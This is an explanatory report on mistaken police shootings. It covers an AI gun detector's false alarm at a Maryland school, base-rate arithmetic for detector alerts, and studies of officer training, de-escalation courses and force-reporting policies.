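Seventeen minutes had passed since the cancellation. Three people had already rejected the camera's possible match, but by the time it reached the patrol car it had become a plain report of an armed person. The officers who drove to the school were in much the same position as Taylor's officers who had heard about a gun, except that the report to the school officers, as the district words it, did not include even the word "appears".

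The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reported the following month that police had drawn their guns on Allen. The students' lawsuit, summarised by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, gives a fuller account. It alleges that at least six police cars pulled up and that eight officers ran at the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers allegedly ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer allegedly remarked, "It's the Omnilert", and another allegedly thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

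Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and issued a report in November 2025, whose main findings The Banner quotes. The position and angle of Allen's hand, and not just the crisp packet, triggered the alert. His hand was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The Inspector General found that someone who zooms in on a phone can easily overlook the cancellation message, and the principal noticed it only after police said the grounds were clear. School officials told investigators that they had trained administrators in person, but they could produce no attendance logs.

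The Inspector General also concluded that the software had shown no bias, because it analyzes a moving object and takes no account of race or gender. That does not rule out bias, because a detector with no information about race can still raise more false alarms about some groups than others, for example if cameras capture the outline of a dark object less clearly against dark skin. Only a comparison of error rates across groups would show whether this happens. Lamont Davis, Allen's grandfather, still believes that race played a part. He also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

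The software raised a false alarm, and the company's reviewer mistakenly forwarded it. The district's reviewers corrected both errors within about two minutes, so human review worked at Kenwood, at least at that stage. The failure was between the cancellation and the people who had already seen the alert. The principal had received a copy for awareness and could still summon armed officers through a separate route after the alert was cancelled. The police department could also have stopped the response, since one of its employees had helped cancel the alert and ten had received the notification.

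On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. Their lawyers, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, allege in the press release *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts and had no adequate procedure for stopping a cancelled one. The students accuse the police of unlawful searches and Omnilert of negligence. Besides damages, they want a court order barring the county and its schools from using the system until they have proper procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The Inspector General's findings support the claim about procedures, but the court has yet to decide whether Omnilert was negligent or the searches were unlawful.

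The district said that the Inspector General's report affirmed its internal review. It accepted the recommendations, retrained its administrators, and still stood by the system after the students sued, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). Omnilert has maintained that its product worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for people to review. That fairly describes the first two minutes, but the text messages were also part of the product, and the Inspector General found that their format made the cancellation easy to miss.

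### The detectors' error record

Kenwood was not the only false alert in the district. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures, lists another at Parkville High School that led staff to move students. The Inspector General's counts are more useful. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) presents them alongside the claims in the lawsuit. Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software initially flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. Together, these figures suggest that fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original flags led to a justified call to the police.

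According to the lawsuit, the same record amounts to a false positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews notes that this goes further than the Inspector General did, because some alerts involved replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. An alert for a realistic replica is a false alarm if the task is to find working guns, but few people would want a detector to ignore the replica.

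Counts of alerts don't include the guns that a detector misses. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 has sued Omnilert and the company that installed its system there, alleging that the software was running but did not identify the attacker's handgun before the shooting began. The suit also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has established any of this. If the software did miss the handgun, it may have failed to recognise a gun that was in clear view, or the gun may never have been properly in view, in which case better software would not have helped.

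Detectors sometimes find guns. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms, and Julian Jones, a Baltimore County councilman, said officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes. Finding six guns is a real benefit, but calculating a detection rate would also require knowing how many guns passed the cameras unnoticed, which ordinary school records don't contain. An independent tester could measure the rate by having people carry real and imitation guns, phones and crisp packets past working cameras in varied light, and recording every result.

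Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a different kind of detector and switched it off in November 2026. Wi-AI, made by CurvePoint, uses no cameras. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for patterns that suggest a concealed weapon. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, and its superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said, "It's not near 95%". CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, replied that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed environmental conditions for the unreliable results. If Hempfield was only a test site, the trial served its purpose, because the school found the problem before relying on the detector.

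Even 95% accuracy would have been a poor target. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of harmless students, a school with 1,000 students would have about 50 false alarms every morning. A detector that never raised an alarm would be well over 95% accurate, because almost no students carry a gun.

### Why most alerts are false

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is real. If *G* means that a gun is present and *A* that the detector raises an alert, then

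$$P(G \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(A \mid G)\,P(G) + P(A \mid \text{no } G)\,P(\text{no } G)}.$$

The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any product. Suppose a gun is present in 1 of every 100,000 scenes, and the detector raises an alert for 99% of scenes with a gun and 0.1% of scenes without one. In 10 million scenes, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Gun present | No gun | Total |
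| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 99 | 10,000 | 10,099 |
| No alert | 1 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,099 alerts are real. The detector classifies 99.9% of scenes correctly, but anyone who treats its alerts as sightings of a gun will be wrong about 99 times out of 100.

Detecting every gun would hardly change this. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would make about 9% of alerts real. For half of them to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless scenes. Where the detector is used matters just as much as the software. If the same detector watched a place where a gun was present in 1 scene out of 10, perhaps because several people had just reported shots there, more than 99% of its alerts would be real.

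A human reviewer improves the odds too. Suppose a reviewer passes on 95% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 94 real alerts and 500 false ones, so nearly 1 in 6 is real. But this assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. The reviewer usually sees the same picture, and one that the software misreads because of glare or an odd grip is more likely than most to fool a person too. At Kenwood, the false alert got past the company's reviewer.

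A gun detector's confidence score often reflects how the software performed on its training images. Guns are far more common in those images than in school corridors, so a 90% score need not mean that nine out of ten such alerts are real. Most people would read it that way, though, and the students' lawyers say that the Kenwood alert showed a 90% probability of a gun.

Suppose a score of 90% was exactly right for a collection in which half the images showed guns. Images with guns would then be nine times as likely as harmless ones to receive that score. In a corridor where a gun is present in 1 scene out of 100,000, the same score would mean a probability of about 1 in 11,000. The probability for the Kenwood alert may well have been higher, since Omnilert's staff had already screened it and the software may use more than one image. But the district's own records, in which fewer than 1% of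 forwarded alerts had required the police, were a better guide than the score. To use them properly, the district would have to count high-scoring alerts separately, as they may be right more often than the rest. Engineers also have ways of correcting the scores themselves.

By the same arithmetic, a start point of 0.88 in the accumulation model, with the values used above, would suit an officer who put the chance of a gun at about 82% before seeing the object and considered both kinds of mistake equally bad. Many officers would think missing a gun is worse, so their lean may reflect fear of being shot as well as belief in the message. Still, an alert that is right once in 100 times justifies very little of that lean. On the Lawyers' Committee's case page, *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers recommend that dispatchers tell responding officers when a call began with an AI alert. That would help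 most if the officers also knew how often those alerts had turned out to be real.

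## Training and posture changes that reduce mistaken shots

On 27 September 2016, police in El Cajon, California, answered a call about a man who was walking in traffic and "not acting like himself". Alfred Olango refused to take his hand out of his pocket, so an officer pointed a gun at him while repeating the order. Olango then quickly pulled out a vaping device and held it towards the officer in both hands, and the officer shot him dead. *Engineering Resilience Into Split-Second Shoot/No Shoot Decisions* (Taylor, 2021) opens with this case because the officer was already aiming before Olango moved, and trainers can change where officers point their guns.

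Such deaths are a small but steady share of police shootings. Taylor cites a Los Angeles Police Department count of 30 among 211 shootings from 2013 to 2017, and a study that found 35 among 385 cases in Philadelphia from 2007 to 2013. Both counts presumably depend a good deal on what the officers said they believed.

### Where the gun points

*Study*, Remsberg's summary for police trainers, describes how Taylor tested the idea. He recruited 313 serving officers from 23 agencies and gave each one a laser pistol in front of a simulator screen. He randomly assigned them to start by aiming at the screen, holding the gun level with the breastbone ("high ready"), or holding it level with the navel ("low ready"). All of them kept their fingers off the trigger. They heard that a prowler appeared to be holding a gun, much as in Taylor's dispatch experiment, and then saw a man ten feet away with his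 hands in his jacket pockets. Six seconds later, the man quickly pulled out his right hand and pointed either a gun or a phone.

| Starting position | Shot the man with the phone | Average time to shoot the man with the gun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aiming | 64% | 0.51 seconds |
| High ready | Over 50% | No significant difference from the others |
| Low ready | 30% | 0.62 seconds |

Every officer who saw the gun fired, including those who started from the lower position. If Taylor split the officers evenly, about 52 saw the phone from each position. On that assumption, the 95% interval for the 34-point gap between aiming and low ready is roughly 16 to 52 points. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

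Taylor offers several explanations. One is that when an officer aims, the gun and both arms hide the suspect's waist and pockets, so the officer may have to guess from a movement of the shoulder. Another is that raising the gun from the navel takes about a tenth of a second, during which the officer sees more of the object and can still stop. In the worked example of the accumulation model, 0.15 seconds of extra deliberation cut mistaken shots from 12% to 5%, so the delay alone could plausibly halve them. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the low position gives both a better view and more time. Only the extra time would help a machine whose weapon doesn't block its camera.

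The delay matters more than Taylor suggested when he told KUNM, a public radio station, that it was "almost an insignificant amount of time". In the experiments by Blair and colleagues, officers beat armed suspects so narrowly that they would have lost some of those exchanges if they had fired 0.11 seconds later. Taylor's experiment doesn't show how often this would happen, because his suspect was on film and couldn't shoot anyone.

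A rough calculation suggests when the trade is worth making. Suppose that shooting a harmless person and an officer being shot are equally bad, and that a proportion *p* of the people who make this sudden movement have guns. Low ready is then better if the delay raises the officer's chance of being shot by less than 34(1 − *p*)/*p* percentage points.

When *p* is 0.5, the limit is 34 points. Blair's officers fired first or tied in 51% of exchanges, and the suspects hit them about half the time, so losing all of those exchanges would add only about 26 points. When *p* is 0.8, the limit drops to 8.5 points and aiming may be safer. This fits Taylor's advice, which covers only people whose hands are out of sight and who may or may not be armed.

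The scenario was designed to provoke mistakes. The dispatcher's message was wrong for every officer who saw the phone, the officers had no cover, and the man thrust the phone at them as if it were a pistol. The 64% rate of mistaken shots among officers who were aiming should therefore not be expected on the street. The difference between positions is more likely to appear there too, although it comes from a single scene without the distractions of a real call.

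KUNM also reports Taylor's view that lowering the muzzle completely cancelled the effect of the dispatcher's warning. He seems to be comparing the 30% here with his earlier experiment, in which 28% of officers who heard no warning shot the man with the phone. But officers at low ready who heard no warning would probably have shot him less often than either group, so the lower muzzle offset the warning's effect without removing it. Taylor advises departments not to write rules restricting officers' choice of position until there is more research.

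### Teaching officers where to look

Conventional firearms training mostly teaches officers to hit a target quickly, and Baldwin and colleagues suspect that it also teaches them to fire whenever they see a weapon. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, Heusler and Sutter (2022) tried to train perception instead. In a 90-minute session, German police cadets learned to watch a suspect's hands and hips instead of the face, keep the muzzle low and keep both eyes open. They practised on photographs of people holding various objects. A control group trained for the same time and fired the same number of rounds, but learned to hit shapes quickly and accurately.

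Before and after the session, each cadet, armed with a service pistol and live ammunition, stood six metres from a paper screen. A filmed robbery suspect pulled out a pistol in one scored scene and something harmless, such as a passport, in the other. Sixty cadets had complete results.

| | Gaze training (35 cadets) | Conventional training (25 cadets) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspect armed | 12 improved, none got worse | 3 improved, 1 got worse |
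| Suspect unarmed | 9 improved, 1 got worse | 10 improved, 2 got worse |

Gaze training clearly helped cadets shoot the armed man, but it gave them no advantage over the control group when the man was unarmed. In that case, each group had a net gain of eight cadets, even though the control group was smaller. Both groups probably improved because they had just taken much the same test, as Heusler and Sutter suspect. They suggest adding a third group that skips the first test, which would show whether that test explains the improvement.

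This doesn't quite fit the muzzle-position result, because the cadets did learn to keep their guns down. In the armed scenes, the time they held the pistol at eye level before firing fell from 2.25 seconds to 0.25. If a low muzzle more than halves mistaken shots, they might have done somewhat better than the control group in the unarmed scenes. But the study was small, and in one of the two scored unarmed scenes the suspect began with both hands empty and in plain view, so a better view may have helped less.

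Two later trials randomly assigned individuals, used a replica pistol that fires plastic pellets, and replaced classroom teaching with a training video. Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024), in *When failure is not an option*, tested 45 senior officers with an average of 13 years' service. After gaze training, their average time to shoot an armed suspect fell from 969 to 551 milliseconds, while the control group stayed at about 940. The same researchers repeated the trial with 52 cadets in *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* (2024). The trained cadets' average time fell from 1,115 to 824 milliseconds, while the control group got slightly slower.

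Nobody in either trial shot an unarmed suspect, before or after training, so the trials can't show whether the training reduces mistaken shots. They also can't show why the officers got faster. Better perception would speed up shots at armed people, but so would a lower threshold for shooting, which would also cause more mistakes when the object was hard to identify. In these films, the phone and wallet were easy to tell from the gun. A useful follow-up would make them harder to distinguish and score each officer on many unarmed scenes instead of one.

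The scoring also hid some mistakes. The researchers counted firing before the gun was clearly visible as a failure to shoot correctly in an armed scene, the same category as never firing. Two of the 52 cadets fired early. The suspect turned out to be armed, but the cadets didn't know that when they fired, and with a different film they would have shot someone holding a wallet.

Li and Cui (2026), in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies and concluded that training improves gaze and response speed but has limited effects on the accuracy of experienced officers. The conclusion is fair, but it is hardly independent support, because the 15 studies include the three German trials.

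### Practice against people who shoot back

In force-on-force training, trainees fight human opponents with real or lightly modified weapons that fire painful but non-lethal rounds. Being frightened and hit in training is meant to make them less overwhelmed in a real fight, and so less inclined to fire at the first thing that moves. The cannon experiment gives some reason to expect this to work.

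In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021) followed 24 American soldiers and marines through a new close-combat course. In its central exercise, two trainees with pistols faced each other with no obstacles between them. The exercise lasted 28 minutes on average, including nearly five minutes of shooting, and each man took an average of 69 hits. Before and after the course, the men cleared a building containing an armed attacker, an aggressive but unarmed person and a passive unarmed person.

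Seven of the 24 soldiers shot at least one unarmed person before the course, and none did afterwards. Everyone who took the tests shot the armed attacker both times, so the men had not just become reluctant to fire. This is the most striking before-and-after change in the training studies covered here, but there was no control group, and Biggs and colleagues say they can't attribute the change to the course. The German cadets improved on a second test whichever training they had received. The soldiers may also have learned what the test contained, even though the building's layout could change.

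The paper's statistics look stronger than they should. It reports a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce the change, but the exact version of the same test gives about 0.016 when seven people improve and nobody gets worse. The paper also counts 24 men in the second test, although one was ill and missed it.

Biggs and colleagues suggest that instructors could also use the course to find trainees who aren't ready for duty, by asking them afterward how long the face-to-face exercise lasted and how many rounds were involved. Men who had shot an unarmed person in the first test underestimated both by more than the other men did. The researchers estimate that each standard deviation of underestimation multiplied the odds of having shot an unarmed person by 93, with an interval from under 2 to over 5,000. That estimate can justify another study, but it is still too imprecise to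 use in deciding anyone's career.

Other force-on-force studies had control groups. In one described by Olma and colleagues, officers trained against an opponent who shot back. Afterwards, they shot well under pressure, while the control group still shot poorly. A later study found the same. These studies mainly show that trained officers can still shoot well when frightened, not that they can better judge whom to shoot. Biggs and colleagues cite evidence that practice alone does not improve decisions under high anxiety.

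### Practising how to stop

The Navy study described earlier linked a better ability to stop with fewer mistaken shots, and several researchers have tried to train that ability directly. According to Olma and colleagues' summary, Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) trained one group of civilians to withhold responses and another to search for objects in pictures. The first group then caused fewer civilian casualties in a simulated shooting task. In another study, experienced police officers did three exercises a day for four weeks, partly to improve their ability to stop, and then performed better than a control group in live-fire tests.

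Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, ran a stricter test. They recruited 73 students and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Over six half-hour sessions at home, one group looked for an armed person among five pictures while ignoring a brightly coloured distractor. The control group did the same search without the distractor. Forty-nine students completed enough of the training for the main analysis.

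The trained group improved on a standard laboratory test in which people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows on either side. That gain may have been a statistical accident, since the group started behind the control group and finished level with it. In a computerised shoot/don't-shoot task, the training produced no detectable benefit, either at first or a month later, in speed, correct shots, mistaken shots or *d′*, the measure of how well people tell threats from non-threats.

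The result for mistaken shots is inconclusive. Harris and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a training effect with how well they fit no effect. For *d′*, the data fitted no effect about three times better, but for mistaken shots the factor was 1.04, which favours neither. The training may also have practised the wrong skill, because ignoring a coloured picture is quite different from stopping a finger that has started to squeeze a trigger. Harris and colleagues note that students pressing keys at home felt little stress, and that journals' preference for positive results may partly explain the earlier successes.

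### Breathing and heart rate

The heart normally speeds up slightly with each breath in and slows with each breath out. Slow breathing, at around five breaths a minute, is associated with activity in the branch of the nervous system that calms the body. In heart-rate feedback training, officers watch their heart rate rise and fall on a screen as they breathe, and learn to calm themselves before and after stressful scenarios. If anxiety pushes officers towards shooting, as the cannon experiment suggests, this training should reduce mistaken shots.

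Judith Andersen, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, helped develop a four-day course of this kind for police. *Reducing Lethal Force Errors by Modulating Police Physiology* (2018) followed 57 front-line officers who received such training during scenarios that required lethal-force decisions. They made significantly fewer errors afterwards, and the improvement lasted 12 months. No other intervention in this section has shown a benefit for that long. But the study compared officers with their own earlier performance, so practice at the scenarios could again explain some of the gain.

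A version with a control group found much less improvement. *Testing the Efficacy of a 1-Day Police Decision-Making and Autonomic Modulation Intervention* (Di Nota, Arpaia and colleagues, 2021) compared 82 officers who took a one-day course with 105 colleagues whose shifts or holidays kept them from attending. The trained officers' error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.9% straight after the course but was back at 3.4% a year later. The control group's rate rose from 4.9% to 6.5% over the year. None of these differences was statistically significant. The course didn't improve the officers' physical response to stress either, and a year later the control group's heart rates rose less during the scenarios.

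Di Nota and colleagues conclude that one day is too short to learn the skill. They may well be right, but the comparison with the four-day course doesn't establish it, because the studies also differ in design. The trial could also easily have missed a modest benefit, because officers made so few errors to begin with and only 65 of the 187 returned after a year. The error rate combined shots at people who posed no lethal threat with failures to shoot people who did, so even a clear drop would not have shown that officers had become more restrained.

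*Physiological stress differentially impacts cognitive performance*, a study of simulated calls involving people in a mental health crisis, found that officers thought best at an intermediate level of arousal and that reduced arousal could lead to lethal force errors. Calming officers as much as possible may therefore not be the right goal.

Newer studies mostly measure outcomes other than mistaken shots. Liang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *A novel integrated training program for police pistol use*, randomly assigned 80 Chinese cadets to slow breathing, mindfulness, both or neither. All three kinds of training lowered heart rates, but the trial measured marksmanship, not mistaken shots. *Deep-Breathing Biofeedback Trainability in a Virtual-Reality Action Game* describes a game in which players must shoot or spare the figures that appear, and breathing slowly widens their field of view. This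 is closer to the real problem because players must control their breathing while deciding whether to shoot, but only nine police trainers took part.

### Practice and racial bias

Some training aims to reduce racial bias in mistaken shots. Plant, Peruche and Butz reported in 2005 that students deciding whether to shoot Black and White suspects in a computer task were initially biased against the Black suspects. Race was unrelated to whether a suspect had a gun, so using it as a cue could only produce mistakes. The bias disappeared with enough practice. Plant and Peruche found the same pattern in police officers.

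The psychologist Joshua Correll and his colleagues later had people who had practised a similar task perform it while something else occupied their minds. The benefit of practice vanished and the bias returned. Practice had apparently taught people to keep race out of their decisions through effort, which they couldn't sustain when their attention was elsewhere. An officer on a call is usually listening to a radio, giving orders and watching for other people, so the second result is probably the better guide to how officers perform on duty.

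Mental load may matter for ordinary mistakes too. Heusler and Sutter suggest that their gaze-trained cadets gained no advantage with unarmed suspects partly because the cadets had also been encouraged to talk to the suspects. If so, a test that lets officers stay silent will overstate the benefit of any training or posture change.

### How the interventions compare

| Intervention | People analysed | Comparison | Last test | Mistaken shots |
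| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low ready instead of aiming (Taylor) | 313 officers | Random assignment | Same session | 30% instead of 64% |
| Gaze training (Heusler and Sutter) | 60 cadets | Whole classes assigned at random | Same day | No advantage over control group |
| Gaze training (Olma and colleagues) | 45 officers, 52 cadets | Random assignment | Same day | None before or after |
| Force-on-force course (Biggs and colleagues) | 24 soldiers and marines | None | After the course | 7 men before, none after |
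| Stopping practice (Harris and colleagues) | 49 students | Random assignment | One month | No clear difference |
| Longer heart-rate training | 57 officers | None | 12 months | Fewer lethal force errors |
| One-day heart-rate training (Di Nota and colleagues) | 187 officers | Assigned by work schedule | 12 months | No significant change in total errors |

Lowering the muzzle has the best evidence because it is the only change in the table that produced fewer mistaken shots than a randomly assigned alternative. It is also easy for officers to remember, although habit or fear might make them raise the gun again on a real call.

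Most of the other evidence comes from people testing their own methods. Christine Sutter co-authored all three gaze-training trials. U of T Mississauga's *Eliminating excessive force* credits Andersen with developing the training, and she also co-authored the one-day trial. She and her colleagues deserve credit for publishing a disappointing result for their own course, which makes the earlier positive one somewhat easier to trust. Harris and colleagues adapted their stopping exercise from a study of tennis players that had found a benefit. Two of them, Mark Wilson and Samuel Vine, had co-authored that study, so the disappointing result for shooting decisions also went against their own earlier work.

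Gaze training is meant to improve perception. In the accumulation model, it should strengthen the evidence officers get from each glance, but so far it has mainly made them faster. Force-on-force and breathing training should reduce an anxious officer's initial bias towards shooting, which the model represents as the start point. Stopping practice works later, between the decision to fire and the shot. These mechanisms are guesses based on what each kind of training asks people to do, because none of the studies fitted the model to its results.

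Holding the muzzle low may improve the officer's view, and it certainly adds time before a shot, even if the officer perceives and decides no better. But the tenth of a second it adds is very little compared with the time an officer could gain by stepping behind a car. Taylor's experiment couldn't measure that gain because its officers had to face the man from ten feet away without cover, but some departments now teach all their officers to use distance and cover this way.

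## Departmental training and rules tested in the field

Police officers usually learn to use distance and cover as part of de-escalation training, which American police adopted well before anyone knew whether it worked. By 2021, 77 of the 100 largest American cities told officers to de-escalate when possible, and by 2024 at least 18 states required the training. Yet when the criminologist Robin Engel and two colleagues looked for evaluations in 2020, they found 64, mostly from nursing and psychiatry, and none from policing. In *Reassessing Police De-Escalation Training*, Engel and Cherkauskas (2026) count eight reasonably rigorous studies of what officers did on duty after such training, with mixed results.

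### Acting before the split second

Police have no agreed definition of de-escalation, but most versions tell officers to talk and listen, keep their distance, get behind cover and wait for help if they can. The officer outside the shop could stop the patrol car further away, stand behind it and call to the man from there. If the man then pulled out a dark object, the officer would still have to work out what it was, but a bullet would be less likely to hit the officer, who could take more time to look. In the accumulation model, cover makes it less risky to set the boundaries further apart. The man might also explain himself before he moved his hand.

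*On the challenges associated with the study of police use of deadly force in the United States* quotes the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, who complains that people usually think about shooting policy in terms of the moment an officer pulls the trigger and overlook everything that had already narrowed the officer's choices.

Officers can narrow those choices themselves. Staller, Koerner and Zaiser (2026), in *Controlling control*, argue that shouted commands and a drawn weapon can frighten a person in crisis into behaviour that officers read as a threat. They report that German police students often return from practical training with the rule "A knife must be met with a gun". The rule closely resembles the habit that Baldwin and colleagues suspected in the Canadian officers who shot a suicidal man. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

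### Chicago: a second reading of the scene

The largest trial tested a course that trains officers in how they interpret a scene. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) starts from the idea that stress and hurry make officers settle on their first impression. An officer who sees a glint in a man's hand in a dark alley may conclude it is a weapon without considering that it could be a bottle or a phone.

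Their course, Situational Decision-making (Sit-D), takes 16 hours in four sessions, usually several weeks apart, with four trainers for every 16 officers. Officers first learn to notice and calm their own stress, partly through breathing exercises while they listen to difficult radio calls. They then practise finding a second explanation for what they see and a second way to respond. Trainers warn them about "thinking traps", such as assuming the worst or sticking to a first impression after the scene has changed. In one exercise, officers describe an encounter as a camera would record it, leaving out any ill intent or disrespect they thought they saw.

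The course also includes about 12 simulator scenarios. UChicago News' *Unique program uses behavioral science to help train police* describes one in which an angry man at a street stop reaches into his pocket for something unknown. After each scenario, trainers ask what else the officer could have concluded or done. About 60% of the scenarios were threatening, so the course did not simply teach officers that most people are harmless.

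The trial covered 2,070 Chicago officers, nearly a fifth of the force. Dube and colleagues randomly assigned 1,059 of them to the course, and the rest, the control group, took different training. Over the four months after the course, the officers assigned to it used non-lethal force 23% less often than the control group, which used it 38 times a month per 1,000 officers. They also made 23% fewer arrests for offences that officers can often handle without an arrest, such as disorderly conduct or disobeying an officer. Their arrests of Black people fell by 11%, while their arrests of other people did not detectably change.

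The reduction in force doesn't seem to be due to officers avoiding work, since an index of police activity, which included traffic stops and recovered guns, did not fall. Complaints, commendations, and the tactics officers used once an encounter had turned forceful also showed no significant change.

The effects seem to fade. Over the full year, the training reduced non-lethal force by 12% and discretionary arrests by 18%. The estimates for the later months are too imprecise to show when the effects began to weaken, but Dube and colleagues expect officers to need refresher sessions.

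About four months after the course, 1,696 of the officers took tests. In one, they watched a driver jump out of his car during a police stop and listed possible reasons for his behavior. Trained officers gave more varied explanations than the control group and were more likely to suggest that the driver needed help. When judging ambiguous photographs, the trained officers remembered more of the evidence against the interpretation they chose. They also reached that interpretation faster, although the researchers had expected them to take longer.

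In the simulator, trained officers were more likely than the others to shoot people who posed a deadly threat. They were therefore better at telling who posed a threat, but there was no detectable difference in how often they shot people who didn't. These results come from only three scenarios, and the trained officers had practised more on the simulator.

### Louisville: training in a random order

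Integrating Communications, Assessment and Tactics (ICAT) puts more weight on distance and time. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing organisation, designed it for encounters with people in crisis who are unarmed or have a weapon other than a gun. It teaches officers to take a "tactical pause" when it is safe, and to keep a "reactionary gap", meaning enough distance to respond if the person attacks.

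Louisville, Kentucky, taught ICAT to 1,049 officers in 2019, over two eight-hour days each. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training*, evaluated it with a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the training but in random order. They sorted the nine patrol divisions into three groups, and officers who were still waiting served as the control group. The first group trained from February to May, the second from May to August and the third from September to November, according to *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, a profile on CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website.

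After training, officers used force against 28% fewer people. Injuries fell by 26% among citizens and by 36% among officers. About half of the citizens' injuries and 60% of the officers' needed no medical attention.

Police use of force in Louisville was already falling before the study. Officers used force against about 51 people a month from 2010 to 2014, 40 a month from 2015 to 2018 and 30 a month during the study. The department had changed its force policy in 2015 and early 2016, and it restricted traffic stops in August 2019, in the middle of the training. In a simple before-and-after comparison, some of that decline might have looked like an effect of ICAT. The staggered rollout largely removes the effects of changes that affected every division equally, but not those of a traffic-stop rule that affected some divisions more than others.

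With three groups, there were only six possible orders, so even the order most favourable to the training had a one in six chance of coming up. The statistical significance of the study's results depends on the assumptions of its regression model as well as on the random draw. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Effective", which looks generous for a single trial of this kind.

Engel and colleagues also surveyed the officers four to six months later. More than 60% said they had used ICAT skills in the previous 60 days, most often the reactionary gap. That fits the idea that distance contributed to the training's effect, but the answers were self-reported. Officers liked the course's formal decision-making model less over time, and over 40% said their supervisors brought up the training once a month or never.

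### Results elsewhere

Engel and Cherkauskas's eight studies cover six different courses. In the table, "no clear change" means that the study found no statistically significant effect.

| Place and course | Comparison | Use of force | Injuries to citizens | Injuries to officers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicago, Sit-D | Random assignment | −23% | Unclear | −48% (days off work) |
| Louisville, ICAT | Random order | −28% | −26% | −36% |
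| Indianapolis, ICAT | Random order | −20% | −25% | No clear change |
| Tempe, PATROL | Random assignment | No clear change | −58% | No clear change |
| Virginia Beach, Basic Skills of Influence | Random assignment | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Fayetteville and Tucson, T3 | Random assignment | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cincinnati, local course adapted from ICAT | Not random | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
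| Camden County, ICAT | Not random | −40% | Not measured | Not measured |

The best evidence for ICAT outside Louisville comes from Indianapolis. In *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (2025), Engel, Corsaro and two colleagues repeated the staggered design with 1,563 officers in six districts. Indianapolis had cut the course to eight hours and dropped the role-play, but use of force still fell by about 20%. The classroom lessons may matter most, or officers may use less force for a while when their department makes a point of teaching restraint.

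Cincinnati's result is harder to explain. Its 893 officers took 12 hours of training, including scenarios, in three blocks, but nothing measurable changed. Engel and Cherkauskas suggest that spreading the blocks over a long period may have weakened the training. But Chicago's sessions were also weeks apart, and its training had a clear effect.

In Camden County, New Jersey, police use of serious force fell by 40% compared with 36 other large departments in the state, but an analysis of individual officers found no significant effect from the training. Trained officers may have influenced their untrained colleagues, which would hide a real effect from the second analysis. Alternatively, the drop may have come from something else that changed in Camden at about the same time.

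Some of the trials may have found no effect only because they were small. The reviewers list 216 officers for Tempe, 294 for Virginia Beach and 451 for Fayetteville and Tucson together. At the Chicago control group's rate, 216 officers would use non-lethal force about eight times a month, so a trial of that size could easily fail to detect a 20% reduction. The large fall in citizens' injuries in Tempe is interesting but needs to be replicated for the same reason.

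Engel co-wrote three of the eight evaluations and the review of them. One of the three is the Cincinnati study, so she and her colleagues have not reported only successes.

### Making officers report a pointed gun

In the 1970s, many American departments followed New York in changing their rules to allow shooting only in defence of life and to require a report of every shot. Researchers reviewing the results in the early 1990s concluded that restrictive policies had generally reduced police shootings substantially without making officers less safe.

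A newer rule requires officers to file a report whenever they point a gun at someone, even if they don't fire. Jennings and Rubado's *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force* (2017) compared more than 1,100 American agencies, using data on 5,141 police shootings from 2000 to 2015. Agencies with this rule had significantly lower rates of fatal shootings, and no other policy in the study showed a significant difference. In a summary for Good Authority, a political science site, Jennings and Rubado estimate that at least 40 fewer people would have died if the ten departments with the highest death rates had required these reports.

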